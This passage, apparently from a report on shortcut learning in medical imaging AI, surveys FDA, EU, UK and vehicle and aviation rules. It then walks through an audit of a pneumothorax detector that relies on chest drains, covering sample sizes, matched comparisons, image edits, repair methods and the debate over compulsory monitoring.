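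The draft defines AI bias as a potential tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way. Its examples of affected groups include those defined by sex, age, healthcare setting and input device, so the definition would cover a model that fails on another make of scanner. The draft also warns that models may rely on "data correlations that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action", which is close to a description of a shortcut.

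To control bias, the FDA suggests representative data in development, testing and monitoring, and separate results for subgroups of patients. It also asks for details that would help a reviewer think of likely cues:

- **Compatible equipment and ways of taking images.** A reviewer could compare these with the equipment in the training data.
- **The clinical circumstances that lead to use.** If a program is meant to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed, a reviewer should ask for its results on patients without a chest drain.
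- **Settings that a user can change, such as alert thresholds.** Hospitals needed very different thresholds on Epic's sepsis model to reach the same sensitivity.

The draft also warns that a model's performance can deteriorate when the systems that supply its input change, perhaps without users noticing. The defect detectors that Kauffmann and colleagues tested performed worse with new image-shrinking software.

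### What American device law requires

Binding quality rules underlie the guidance. They require a developer to validate a device's design under real or simulated conditions of use, control later design changes, and investigate the causes of faults. Since February 2026 they have largely followed the international standard ISO 13485. The rules could support a shortcut audit, because a test on photographs without rulers hardly simulates a clinic whose photographs include them. But the FDA generally does not assess compliance with them when it reviews a 510(k) application.

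Developers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. That duty covers products in use, but it depends on somebody noticing that the device was involved, and a shortcut usually leaves no sign that it was.

The FDA has also agreed on broad, voluntary principles with its British and Canadian counterparts. AuntMinnie's *Global regulators unveil initiative on development of safe AI* lists the ten they published in 2021, which include representative study data, independence between training and test data, and monitoring of models in use. The explanation of independence is the most useful part for an auditor. The regulators say developers should make sure that no patient appears in both sets and should also consider dependence through the site and the way the data were acquired. A random split of one hospital's images would fall short of this.

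### Changing a model after approval

A developer that retrains a cleared model may need to apply to the FDA again, which gives it a reason to leave a known weakness alone. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can describe intended changes in its original application, together with how it will make and test them. If the FDA authorises this plan, the developer can carry out those changes without a new application. The current version of the document, from August 2025, is final, although it too is guidance.

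For example, a company might expect clinics to buy new cameras and plan to retrain its skin classifier on pictures from them. The plan would let the company quickly address a cue tied to the old cameras, but retraining could introduce a new shortcut if one clinic supplied most of the new melanoma pictures. A minimum AUC on a random sample of the new pictures would not catch this shortcut, but the plan might catch it if it also required a separate score for each camera.

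In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline. The request did not impose any requirements.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. One idea is a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a device would go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation. The benchmarks would need careful checking, because Asadi and colleagues showed that a model with no access to images can beat radiologists on a set of X-ray questions. Developers might also have to monitor the foundation model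 their product is built on, which another company may control.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would have drawbacks as well as benefits for detecting shortcuts, because monitoring can easily miss errors that look like ordinary oversights.

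In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy on software that supports clinical decisions. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concludes that more AI tools can probably now reach doctors without FDA review. Exemption still depends mainly on whether a professional can understand the basis of a recommendation. The change affects risk scores more than X-ray programs, because American law defines software that analyses medical images as a device.

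### A duty on American hospitals

The clearest American duty on operators comes from civil-rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. Under a 2024 health department rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties took effect in May 2025 and apply regardless of when the hospital bought the tool or whether the FDA reviewed it.

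The duty to search depends on the model's inputs. It clearly covers a risk score that has a field for the patient's age. A network that infers a patient's race from a chest X-ray has no field for race, so a hospital could argue that it need not search for it. The rule's general ban on discrimination through such tools would still apply, but the hospital might never learn that the network was discriminating.

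The rule also covers only a short list of characteristics, so a hospital could comply fully without checking whether its software reacts to ink, chest drains or the make of the scanner. But a hospital that keeps an inventory of its tools and tests them separately for men and women has already done much of the work for a wider audit.

### British experiments

Great Britain requires developers to monitor medical devices after sale, and stricter rules on this took effect in June 2025. It also accepts devices with the European CE mark, so many products sold there have been through a European assessment.

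The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been working out how AI should change these rules. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a programme that works with selected developers to test ways of regulating their products. A national commission on AI in healthcare, set up in September 2025, advises the agency on a new framework. Neither the programme nor the commission creates duties for developers or hospitals. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes a conference session at which British and American officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI. The two countries may therefore adopt similar approaches.

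### Cars, aircraft and machines

The AI Act applies only indirectly to cars, aircraft and trains. When the Commission adopts new rules under the laws for those industries, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Omnibus added this instruction to seven more articles of EU aviation law. Taking the requirements into account is a weaker obligation than applying them, and an airline cannot rely on Article 10 until aviation rules contain a similar provision.

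Machinery now falls under the same indirect system. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Union excludes systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety. The requirements would therefore cover a camera that stops a press when a hand comes near, but not software that rejects badly printed toothbrushes, even if that software had learned to judge them by the background.

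UN Regulation 157, the best-established international rule on car automation, covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane and can drive it on motorways. In countries that apply it, the approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the vehicle. UN negotiators have also drafted wider rules for automated driving, which would require manufacturers to make a structured argument that the system is safe and to report on its performance in use. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including how to manage training and test data.

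This approach allows shortcut tests but does not necessarily lead manufacturers to run them. A manufacturer could support its safety argument by inserting pedestrians into real scenes, as Theodoridis and colleagues did. It could also cite millions of uneventful kilometres, but that record would do little to reveal whether a model brakes for pedestrians only where they usually appear.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed proposals on the trustworthiness of AI in November 2025. In earlier guidance, EASA asked developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the data represent them completely. Good coverage does not rule out shortcuts, however. A dataset can include every type of runway and every kind of weather but show one type of runway mostly in fog, so a model could learn to use fog as a cue for that type.

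### What the FDA's public files contain

Regulators rarely publish technical documentation, so outsiders have to work from summaries. The FDA publishes a summary, usually written by the developer, for most devices it clears. Researchers have reviewed these summaries several times.

The first large review came from Stanford University and covered AI devices that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2020. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) summarizes the review and reports that few developers had tested their devices with doctors using the output in practice. The full article, by Wu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, reports that 126 of the 130 devices had been tested only on past cases. The devices' files showed testing at more than one site for 37 devices and results for demographic subgroups for 17.

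To show why the number of sites matters, the Stanford team used X-rays from their own hospital to train a model to find collapsed lungs, then tested it at two other hospitals. Stanford HAI reports that the model was almost 10% less accurate at those hospitals. At the Boston hospital, it also did better on white patients than on Black patients. The team did not test whether chest drains or any other cue caused the drop in accuracy, and a different mix of patients could have contributed.

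Two reviews from 2025 covered many more devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues) examined 691, and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues) examined 903. Many of the same products appear in both reviews.

| Review | Devices | Testing | Subgroups and patients | Training data |
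|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | 130 | 37 had a test at more than one site | 17 gave subgroup results | – |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 691 | 323 did not give the study design | 660 lacked demographic information | 368 did not give the sample size |
| Windecker and colleagues (2025) | 903 | 505 reported a study of clinical performance | 145 gave results by sex, 117 by age | – |

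The reviews used different definitions, so the rows do not form a proper trend, but they show little sign of major progress. About 13% of devices in the first review had any subgroup results, and about 16% of those in the last had results by sex.

The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a developer may have run a test that the public summary omits. An FDA reviewer may, for example, have examined results for each scanner. Reviews of these summaries measure disclosure, which is what matters to a hospital choosing between products, but they cannot establish how thoroughly developers test.

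European buyers have even less public information. Device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of device, which excludes most diagnostic software. The AI Act will create a public database of high-risk systems, but the duty to register covers the uses listed in the Act, not medical devices as such. A hospital usually has to ask the developer or look for published studies.

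### Reading a file for shortcuts

A public summary can seldom show that a model uses a shortcut, but it may show whether the developer's tests could have detected one.

| Entry in the file | What a reader can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test sites | Whether any test site supplied no training data | Whether the sites share a cue |
| Where sick and healthy cases came from | Whether the site or scanner could have predicted the diagnosis | Whether the model used it |
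| Separate score for each site | Whether performance depends on the site | Why it differs |
| Results by sex and age | Whether the model works less well for some patients | The effect of rulers, drains and other unrecorded cues |
| Excluded images | Which cues the test avoided | How the model behaves when they appear |

The second row is often the most revealing and the easiest to overlook. A summary might report 500 positive cases from a cancer centre and 500 negative ones from a screening clinic. Every difference between the two sites then predicts whether a case is positive, as it did in the COVID-19 datasets, so no overall score from that test is a reliable measure of how well the model detects the disease.

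A long list of test sites can also make a system seem more reliable than it is if the developer reports only one combined score. Zech and colleagues showed in their pneumonia study that mixing images from different hospitals can inflate that score.

Small samples make this worse. Wu and colleagues found a median of 300 cases in the files that gave a sample size. Suppose a developer tests a program on 300 patients at three hospitals, including 20 with the disease at each hospital, and it detects 54 of those 60. The summary reports a sensitivity of 90%. But the program might have detected all the patients with the disease at the first two hospitals and only 14 of 20 at the third. Its sensitivity there would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The combined figure doesn't show this difference, and the third hospital's sample is too small to measure it well.

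The FDA's draft guidance would make such problems easier to spot if developers followed it. It includes an example model card, which is a short standard description of a model and its tests, and shows how to put one in the public summary. Listing the number of sick and healthy patients from each site and each scanner would take only a few lines of the card and would let a hospital repeat the simplest check on the data without seeing the images.

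## An audit procedure, step by step

No rule in force sets out a method for finding shortcuts, so an auditor has to adapt a more general one. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for finding out how a medical AI system fails, adapted from a framework that Raji and colleagues designed for organisations auditing their own AI. The auditor defines what the system is for, maps where it could go wrong, gathers documents and data, runs tests and then decides what to do about any failures.

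Their definition of an error suits the search for shortcuts. It counts a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way, because such a system is likely to make mistakes later. By this definition, a program that recognises a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by the chest drain used to treat it has made an error even if the lung has collapsed.

### A trial on hip fractures

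Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the procedure to a hip-fracture detector. The detector came from the Adelaide group whose earlier network kept its AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched patients by scanner and department.

The detector did very well in ordinary tests, with an AUC of 0.994 on 400 X-rays from Adelaide, where five radiologists scored 0.969, and 0.980 on 81 X-rays from Stanford. But at the threshold chosen in advance, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% in Adelaide to 75.0% at Stanford, which the researchers thought would make it unusable there. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity at Stanford to 97.4% but reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. An auditor should therefore test a product at the threshold the hospital will use.

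A radiologist then examined the detector's ten errors on the Adelaide X-rays and noticed several abnormal bones and joints, for example from Paget's disease. The team searched all 400 X-rays for similar cases and found six. The detector got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%, so the result is a reason to collect more cases rather than a measurement of the error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues make no stronger claim, because they see the purpose of an audit as discovering possible failures.

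The Adelaide data did not record which scanner had taken each image, so the team could not test for the kind of cue that had undermined the Mount Sinai hip-fracture model.

### What each auditor can do

An audit for shortcut learning can be arranged in eight steps, but auditors differ in what they have access to. Developers have full access to the training data and the model, and a regulator may be able to demand the same access. A hospital or outside auditor with access only to outputs can submit cases and read the results. A hospital that has not yet bought the product may have only its own images and diagnoses.

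| Step | Full access | Outputs only | Local data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the intended use | Write it | Compare it with the planned use | Compare it with the planned use |
| 2. List suspect cues | Ask clinicians or engineers, and search the training data | Ask local staff | Ask local staff |
| 3. Check the data | Training and test data | Own test cases and the supplier's data sheet | Own cases and the supplier's data sheet |
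| 4. Run stratified and intervention tests | Yes, including tests that retrain the model | Yes, if the product accepts the test images | Prepare the cases only |
| 5. Inspect the model | Heat maps, clusters and probes | Only heat maps that the product displays | No |
| 6. Judge severity | Yes, with advice from operators | Yes | Only from other people's results |
| 7. Decide | Warn, restrict, retrain or withdraw | Warn staff, restrict use or stop | Buy, refuse or ask for a trial |
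| 8. Monitor | Combine reports from operators | Log outputs, cues and outcomes | Log cues and outcomes |

Liu and colleagues argue that auditors get most of the benefit of seeing a model's code if they can submit new cases, and that developers should let them. The skin-cancer tests support this argument, because researchers measured the effects of ink and scale bars from the outputs alone. However, those researchers already suspected these cues. Access to the model itself is more useful when an auditor is looking for an unknown shortcut.

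They also give the complete training data a low priority, because errors on training cases are a poor guide to errors in use. The data matters more in an audit for shortcuts, because it can show whether a cue predicted the diagnosis, though a data sheet with the right counts may be enough for that.

### Planning an audit of a pneumothorax detector

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the supplier offers a trial with access to outputs only. The hospital first writes down the intended use, which is to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed so that a radiologist reads those X-rays sooner. This makes a chest drain an invalid cue, because a drain is used to treat a collapsed lung that someone has already noticed. The intended use also determines the harm from a miss, which would be a delay if a radiologist still reads every X-ray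 but could be a missed diagnosis if nobody does.

Next, the auditor asks a radiologist, a radiographer and a nurse what happens to a patient between the first suspicion of a collapsed lung and the X-ray. They suggest five cues: the drain, a portable scanner, a patient lying flat, monitoring wires and the ward. For each one, they note why it might accompany a collapsed lung and whether the program is allowed to use it. In a factory, the auditor would ask process engineers about lighting, batches and the surface under each part.

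To check the data, the hospital asks the supplier how many training images of collapsed and healthy lungs contained a drain. It also counts drains in its own archive and finds them on 60% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others. A program that detected only drains would reach an AUC of about 0.78 on those images, so a respectable overall score would be little evidence that a program can recognize a collapsed lung.

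### How many patients to test

The hospital expects a sensitivity near 85% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of patients with a collapsed lung that it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.85 and d = 0.05, n is about 196. The hospital wants a separate estimate for patients with and without a drain, so it needs 196 of each. If it sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, of which 80 have no drain, collecting the second group will take almost two and a half years. It can save time by using archived X-rays or sharing the work with other hospitals.

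The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but several X-rays of the same patient are not. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, consulted 92 experts about this and other mistakes in testing AI on surgical videos, and compiled recommended practices. They found that ignoring the structure of the data, such as the many frames from each operation, can make results look more certain than they are.

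Multiple X-rays from the same patient can also provide less information than the same number from different patients. If 196 images come from 49 patients, four from each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the images carry as much information as about 78 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 8 percentage points instead of 5. The simplest solution is to use one X-ray per patient in each group.

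Reinke and colleagues also warn against careless averaging. In one of their examples, the average score over a whole operation hides much worse results in its two most important phases. For video, the auditor also needs to measure stability over time, because a system whose answer flickers from frame to frame can have higher accuracy than a steadier one.

### Comparing collapses of the same size

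Suppose the program detects 186 of the 196 collapsed lungs with a drain (95%) and 147 of the 196 without one (75%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The gap is 20 points, with an interval of about 13 to 27, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 patients in each group, the interval would be about 7 to 33, which is still enough to reveal a problem of this size but not to measure it well.

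The gap does not yet show that the program relies on drains, because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. A program could ignore drains and detect 99% of large collapses and 59% of small ones. If 90% of the collapses with a drain are large, but only 40% of those without, size alone would produce the whole gap, with a sensitivity of 95% for collapses with a drain and 75% for those without.

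The auditor therefore has to compare collapses of similar size:

| Size of collapse | Detected with a drain | Detected without a drain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 137 of 140 (98%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | 10 points |
| Small | 49 of 56 (88%) | 59 of 96 (61%) | 26 points |
| All | 186 of 196 (95%) | 147 of 196 (75%) | 20 points |

In these invented results, a gap remains at both sizes. An auditor can match at most 100 pairs of large collapses and 56 pairs of small ones across the two groups. With that mix of sizes in both groups, the overall gap falls from 20 points to about 16, with an interval of roughly 9 to 22, so size explains about 4 points of the original gap. Two size bands are crude, though, and an auditor could match patients more closely by measuring each collapse in millimetres.

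### Removing the drain from the image

Even with perfect matching by size, patients with a drain may more often lie flat or have their X-ray taken with a portable scanner, and the program could be using either cue. To separate the drain's effect from the effects of these cues, the auditor has an image editor erase the drain from all 196 X-rays. As a sham edit, the editor erases a monitoring wire of similar length from another copy of each image.

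| Version of the 196 X-rays | Collapses detected |
|---|---|
| Original | 186 |
| Wire erased | 184 |
| Drain erased | 158 |

The model loses 28 detections when the drain is erased and 2 when the wire is erased, so about 26 detections, or 13 points, depend specifically on the drain. If erasing the drain had made no more difference than erasing the wire, the auditor would have checked the scanner and the patient's position next as possible shortcuts.

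The auditor should also test for false alarms by editing drains into X-rays of healthy lungs. If the hospital takes X-rays shortly before and after removing a drain from a recovered patient, it can make the same comparison without editing any images.

The next step is to inspect the model, but this hospital can only ask the supplier for heat maps. A developer could cluster the heat maps to find cues the staff had not suggested. In the hip-fracture audit, heat maps highlighted the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck but often not visible breaks in the outer edge. This might explain why the detector missed one badly displaced fracture, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not think a single error was enough to show whether it did.

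### Judging severity

Liu and colleagues rank the risks by combining three scores: how much harm a failure would do, how often it would happen, and how likely staff are to notice it in time. The hip-fracture audit scored harm and frequency from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning possible injury or death for harm and several times a day for frequency. The audit left out the third score because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so nearly all would have received the same value.

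The program would miss 20 of the hospital's 80 collapsed lungs without a drain each year at a sensitivity of 75%, and 4 at 95%. Each miss could cause serious harm, so the harm score is 4, while the frequency is somewhere between the extremes. False alarms in recovered patients who still have a drain may be more common, but they usually do less harm because doctors are already watching these patients.

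Liu and colleagues stress that such a score only ranks risks and cannot show whether a system is safe. The hospital needs a separate pass mark, chosen before it sees any results. Suppose it required the lower end of the interval for undrained patients to be at least 80%. The interval runs from about 69% to 81%, so the program would fail.

### The audit documents

An audit needs a written record so that another team can check it and repeat it after an update. Six documents cover the essentials:

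| Document | Contents | Example for the pneumothorax detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data sheet | Sources, labels, exclusions, and counts of each cue among sick and healthy cases | Drains by diagnosis, hospital and scanner |
| Register of suspected cues | Who suggested each cue, why it might predict the answer, whether the system may use it, and the test result | Drain: invalid for finding unnoticed collapses |
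| Test protocol | Cases, sample sizes, matching, edits, alarm threshold and pass mark, with a date before the first test | One X-ray per patient in each group, and a pass mark of 80% |
| Results by stratum | Counts and confidence intervals for every planned group, including those too small to judge | 59 of 96 small collapses detected without a drain |
| Residual risks | Known faults, untested cues and missing groups | No test of portable scanners |
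| Conditions for re-audit | Events or dates that require a new test | New software, new scanner, or a change in the use of drains |

Fixing the protocol in advance stops the auditor from choosing groups after seeing the results. Unplanned searches are still valuable, as with the abnormal hips, but the report should label them exploratory. Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample.

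They also ask for a diagram of each step the data goes through between the scanner and the model, which would draw attention to steps such as resizing, the weak point of the factory detectors. The register and the residual risks need particular care because they show what nobody tested. A finding of no shortcuts means little without a list of the cues the auditor looked for.

### Responding to a finding

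A warning is the quickest response, and it works best when staff can control the cue, such as ink on a mole. Liu and colleagues suggest standardising or removing the left-or-right markers on X-rays. But a hospital can't remove a patient's drain to make the software more reliable. It could warn radiologists that a negative result is less reliable for patients without a drain, though they may forget the warning when busy.

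Restricting use is safer if staff can recognise the affected patients before the software runs. For the hip-fracture detector, the proposal was to monitor patients with deformed bones and exclude them if more cases confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues point out that such exclusions can leave some groups with worse care. For the pneumothorax detector, excluding undrained patients would remove the people it was bought to find. The hospital could instead let the program move an X-ray up the queue but never down, with a radiologist still reading every image.

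The developer can also retrain the model, although the retrained model may need new regulatory approval. Changing the alarm threshold is easier and was enough to restore the hip-fracture detector's sensitivity at Stanford, but it would not remove the pneumothorax detector's reliance on drains. A lower threshold would catch more collapsed lungs without drains but also cause more false alarms, perhaps especially in recovered patients with drains.

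If none of these measures makes the product safe enough, the hospital should withdraw it. Sudden withdrawal can also do harm, for example if the hospital has reorganised its staff around the product, so the hospital should plan how it would return to the old routine. Whether or not it withdraws the product, it should report the fault to the developer and the regulator, even if a radiologist caught every error, because another hospital may lack that safeguard.

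### How well repairs work

Two studies from 2026 compare ways of making a model rely less on a shortcut. Both used research models, so their results can guide what a developer might try but are not evidence about products.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five repair methods in nine settings. They deliberately made eight of the settings hard, with 1,000 images each and a cue that matched the answer in 98% of the images of one or both classes. In one, almost all the tissue slides with cancer came from one hospital and almost all the healthy ones came from another, whose slides had a different colour cast. The unrepaired model correctly classified 99% of the images used to tune it, which had the same pattern, but only 55.3% of a balanced test set.

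The table gives results for the three medical settings. Each number is the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of cue and correct answer. For methods that require labels showing which images contain the cue, the results use the true labels.

| Method | How it works | Slides, both classes tied to a hospital | Slides, only cancer tied to a hospital | Ovarian follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
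| No repair | – | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on the groups the model handles worst | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the model's activations | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for responding to that direction | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
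| CFKD | Adds edited images in which the cue has changed but the right answer has not | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine settings. When only the cancer slides were tied to a hospital, it did not improve the average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. CFKD relies on an expert to judge the edited images. In the study, a second model trained on balanced data did this instead, and a human expert might do better or worse. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

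The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps, but could not get usable ones in four of the nine settings. On some slides, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar instead of the colour cast. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to outline the clusters by hand.

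Choosing between repairs was also difficult. In the eight hard settings, the set used to compare them had only two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer in that position would probably gain more from collecting further rare cases, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one, than from trying another method.

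Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, studied methods that reduce a model's use of a known cue by separating it from the disease. One approach splits the embedding into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for the cue, then trains the model to minimise

classification error + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

A larger λ pushes the model harder to separate the two kinds of information. The researchers tested such methods on handwritten digits, eye scans and chest X-rays. In the X-ray test, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex.

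The best models combined separation with rebalancing, which means training more often on rare combinations of cue and disease. Using both methods was more robust than rebalancing alone and took a similar amount of computing. Müller and Berens also found differences between embeddings that did not appear in the classification scores, so a good score after a repair does not prove that the model has separated the cue from the disease.

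For the pneumothorax detector, a reasonable first fix would be to rebalance the training data for drains and add a separation method. The auditor should then repeat the whole protocol on new patients, because a model that can no longer use the drain may start to rely on the portable scanner.

### Monitoring a cue that stays common

Drift monitoring compares recent inputs, outputs or error rates with an earlier baseline and raises an alarm when they change. It can miss a shortcut if the cue remains as common as before. In the example, 60% of collapsed lungs have a drain, so the overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75%, or 87%. If doctors keep using drains at the same rate, sensitivity will still be about 87% next year, and the monitor will raise no alarm even though the program misses 20 undrained collapses a year.

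If the share with a drain fell to 30%, sensitivity would drop to 81% and the monitor might raise an alarm. But by then the hospital would have used the faulty program for some time. To find the fault earlier, it should keep a record for each X-ray of:

- the program's score, alarm threshold and software version
- the suspect cues, such as a drain, the scanner's serial number and the patient's position
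- the final diagnosis, preferably from someone who had not seen the program's output
- the time of the X-ray and of any drain inserted afterwards

The hospital can then calculate sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain. Finding the collapses that both the program and the staff missed is harder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reliable diagnoses are often unavailable in routine use and suggest weaker sources, such as user feedback and adverse event registers.

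The times in the log can also help find missed collapses. If a patient receives a drain within two days of a negative result, a radiologist should re-read the earlier X-ray. Some of these cases will be misses, though in others the lung may have collapsed after the X-ray. The radiologist should also review a random sample of negative X-rays from patients who received no drain, since some missed collapses never lead to one.

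Liu and colleagues recommend considering a hard stop, a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the system. This level has to allow for chance. If the true sensitivity in undrained patients is 75%, measured sensitivity will fall below 70% in about one in ten batches of 100 cases. A hospital that set its minimum at 70% would therefore sometimes shut down a system that had not changed.

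The hospital should also keep the edited and unedited X-rays from the original audit and run them through the software again after every update. Because the images are the same, any change in the drain's effect on the scores must come from the software or its settings. The supplier should not receive these images, since it could train the next version on them and make the test useless.

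## Whether review of systems in use should be compulsory

This procedure is voluntary for hospitals, and the people who would have to do the work disagree about who should be required to do it.

The clearest statements of the groups' positions come from the United States. The FDA received more than 100 comments after it asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in real use, according to MedTech Dive. The comments are about monitoring in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what each group would think of a compulsory shortcut audit.

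Hospitals, surgeons and patients wanted more monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests new requirements for manufacturers, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. Manufacturers' groups opposed new rules. AdvaMed said existing quality rules were enough, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. The Health Innovation Alliance, which represents patient advocates and healthcare providers among others, also preferred the existing framework, but RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes it as accepting mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices.

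The researcher Klaus-Robert Müller has called for systems in use to be examined systematically, though not for a law requiring this. He also said that systems relying on shortcuts were "completely useless in practice" (Fraunhofer HHI, 2019). That goes too far, since the skin-cancer classifier that reacted to ink worked well when no ink was present.

### Arguments for compulsion

The main argument for compulsory review is that good average performance can hide a shortcut, so nobody has a reason to look for it. MDMA replies that manufacturers must already collect feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. But those duties depend on someone noticing a fault, and errors caused by a shortcut rarely stand out. Andrea Downing, president of the patients' group the Light Collective, told the FDA that patients experience AI errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which the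 usual measures rarely record. The needless biopsies that ink could cause would be extra tests of this kind.

MDMA also argues that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring, but the evidence is against this. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested a program that reads breast X-rays. The share of women it would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. The program needed a separate alarm threshold for each version of that software. A clinic would soon notice three times as many recalls, but it might overlook a change that made the program miss more cancers.

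A second argument is that buyers can't see the training data. The American Hospital Association says the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws harder for hospitals to find. This is a good reason to make developers disclose how often each suspected cue appeared among sick and healthy patients. It is a weaker reason to make them commission a full audit, because a large hospital could do much of the testing itself once it had those counts.

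The third argument concerns older systems. The European AI Act mostly exempts products sold before its high-risk duties begin. Age alone doesn't make these products unsafe, but hospitals may use them for another decade, and a shortcut audit that applied only to new products would miss them.

### Does the cue matter if the system works?

Some researchers who want much more testing would still question the need to search for shortcuts. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that what matters is whether a model works at the hospital that uses it. Many models rely on "operational inputs", which reflect how a hospital delivers care, so they may be useful there without working anywhere else. Youssef and colleagues would even be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ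 so much between the three.

One proposal is recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records, then runs it in "silent mode", storing its outputs and comparing them with the true diagnoses. The hospital can use these cases to fine-tune the model, and it repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use. On this view, a hospital need not care whether the model recognises which scanner produced an image, as long as it detects the disease.

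The usual reply is that the cue a program relies on can disappear without notice. Suppose a program relies on traces left by one scanner and detects 90% of cases at a hospital that sees 25 patients with the disease each month. The hospital replaces the scanner, and sensitivity falls to 70%. The program now misses five more patients a month, or up to 30 before the next test if the hospital tests every six months. If an audit had identified the traces as a cue, the hospital would have known about the risk before it replaced the scanner.

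This reply fails if the hospital retests before using the new scanner, or if it checks every month and learns the true diagnoses quickly. It also fails for a cue that is unlikely to disappear, such as a second biomarker that accompanies the first for biological reasons.

The case for compulsory review is much more convincing in breast screening, where a missed cancer may take years to come to light. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography software, used 39 months of follow-up for its retrospective study. A clinic can't wait that long to discover that a program has stopped working.

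Even if nothing changes, local validation can miss a shortcut. The pneumothorax detector's steady overall sensitivity hid its weakness in patients without a chest drain, and local validation would reveal this only if the hospital already suspected that the detector relied on drains. Fine-tuning on local cases could even strengthen the shortcut if most of the hospital's patients with collapsed lungs had drains.

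The two approaches are therefore related. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) traces local validation partly to Futoma and colleagues, who wanted researchers to ask when, how and why a system works. Explaining why a system works requires finding out which cues it uses. A hospital that runs frequent, well-designed local tests has less need for a shortcut audit than a hospital that doesn't, but it still needs a list of cues to test.

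### When the audit is wrong

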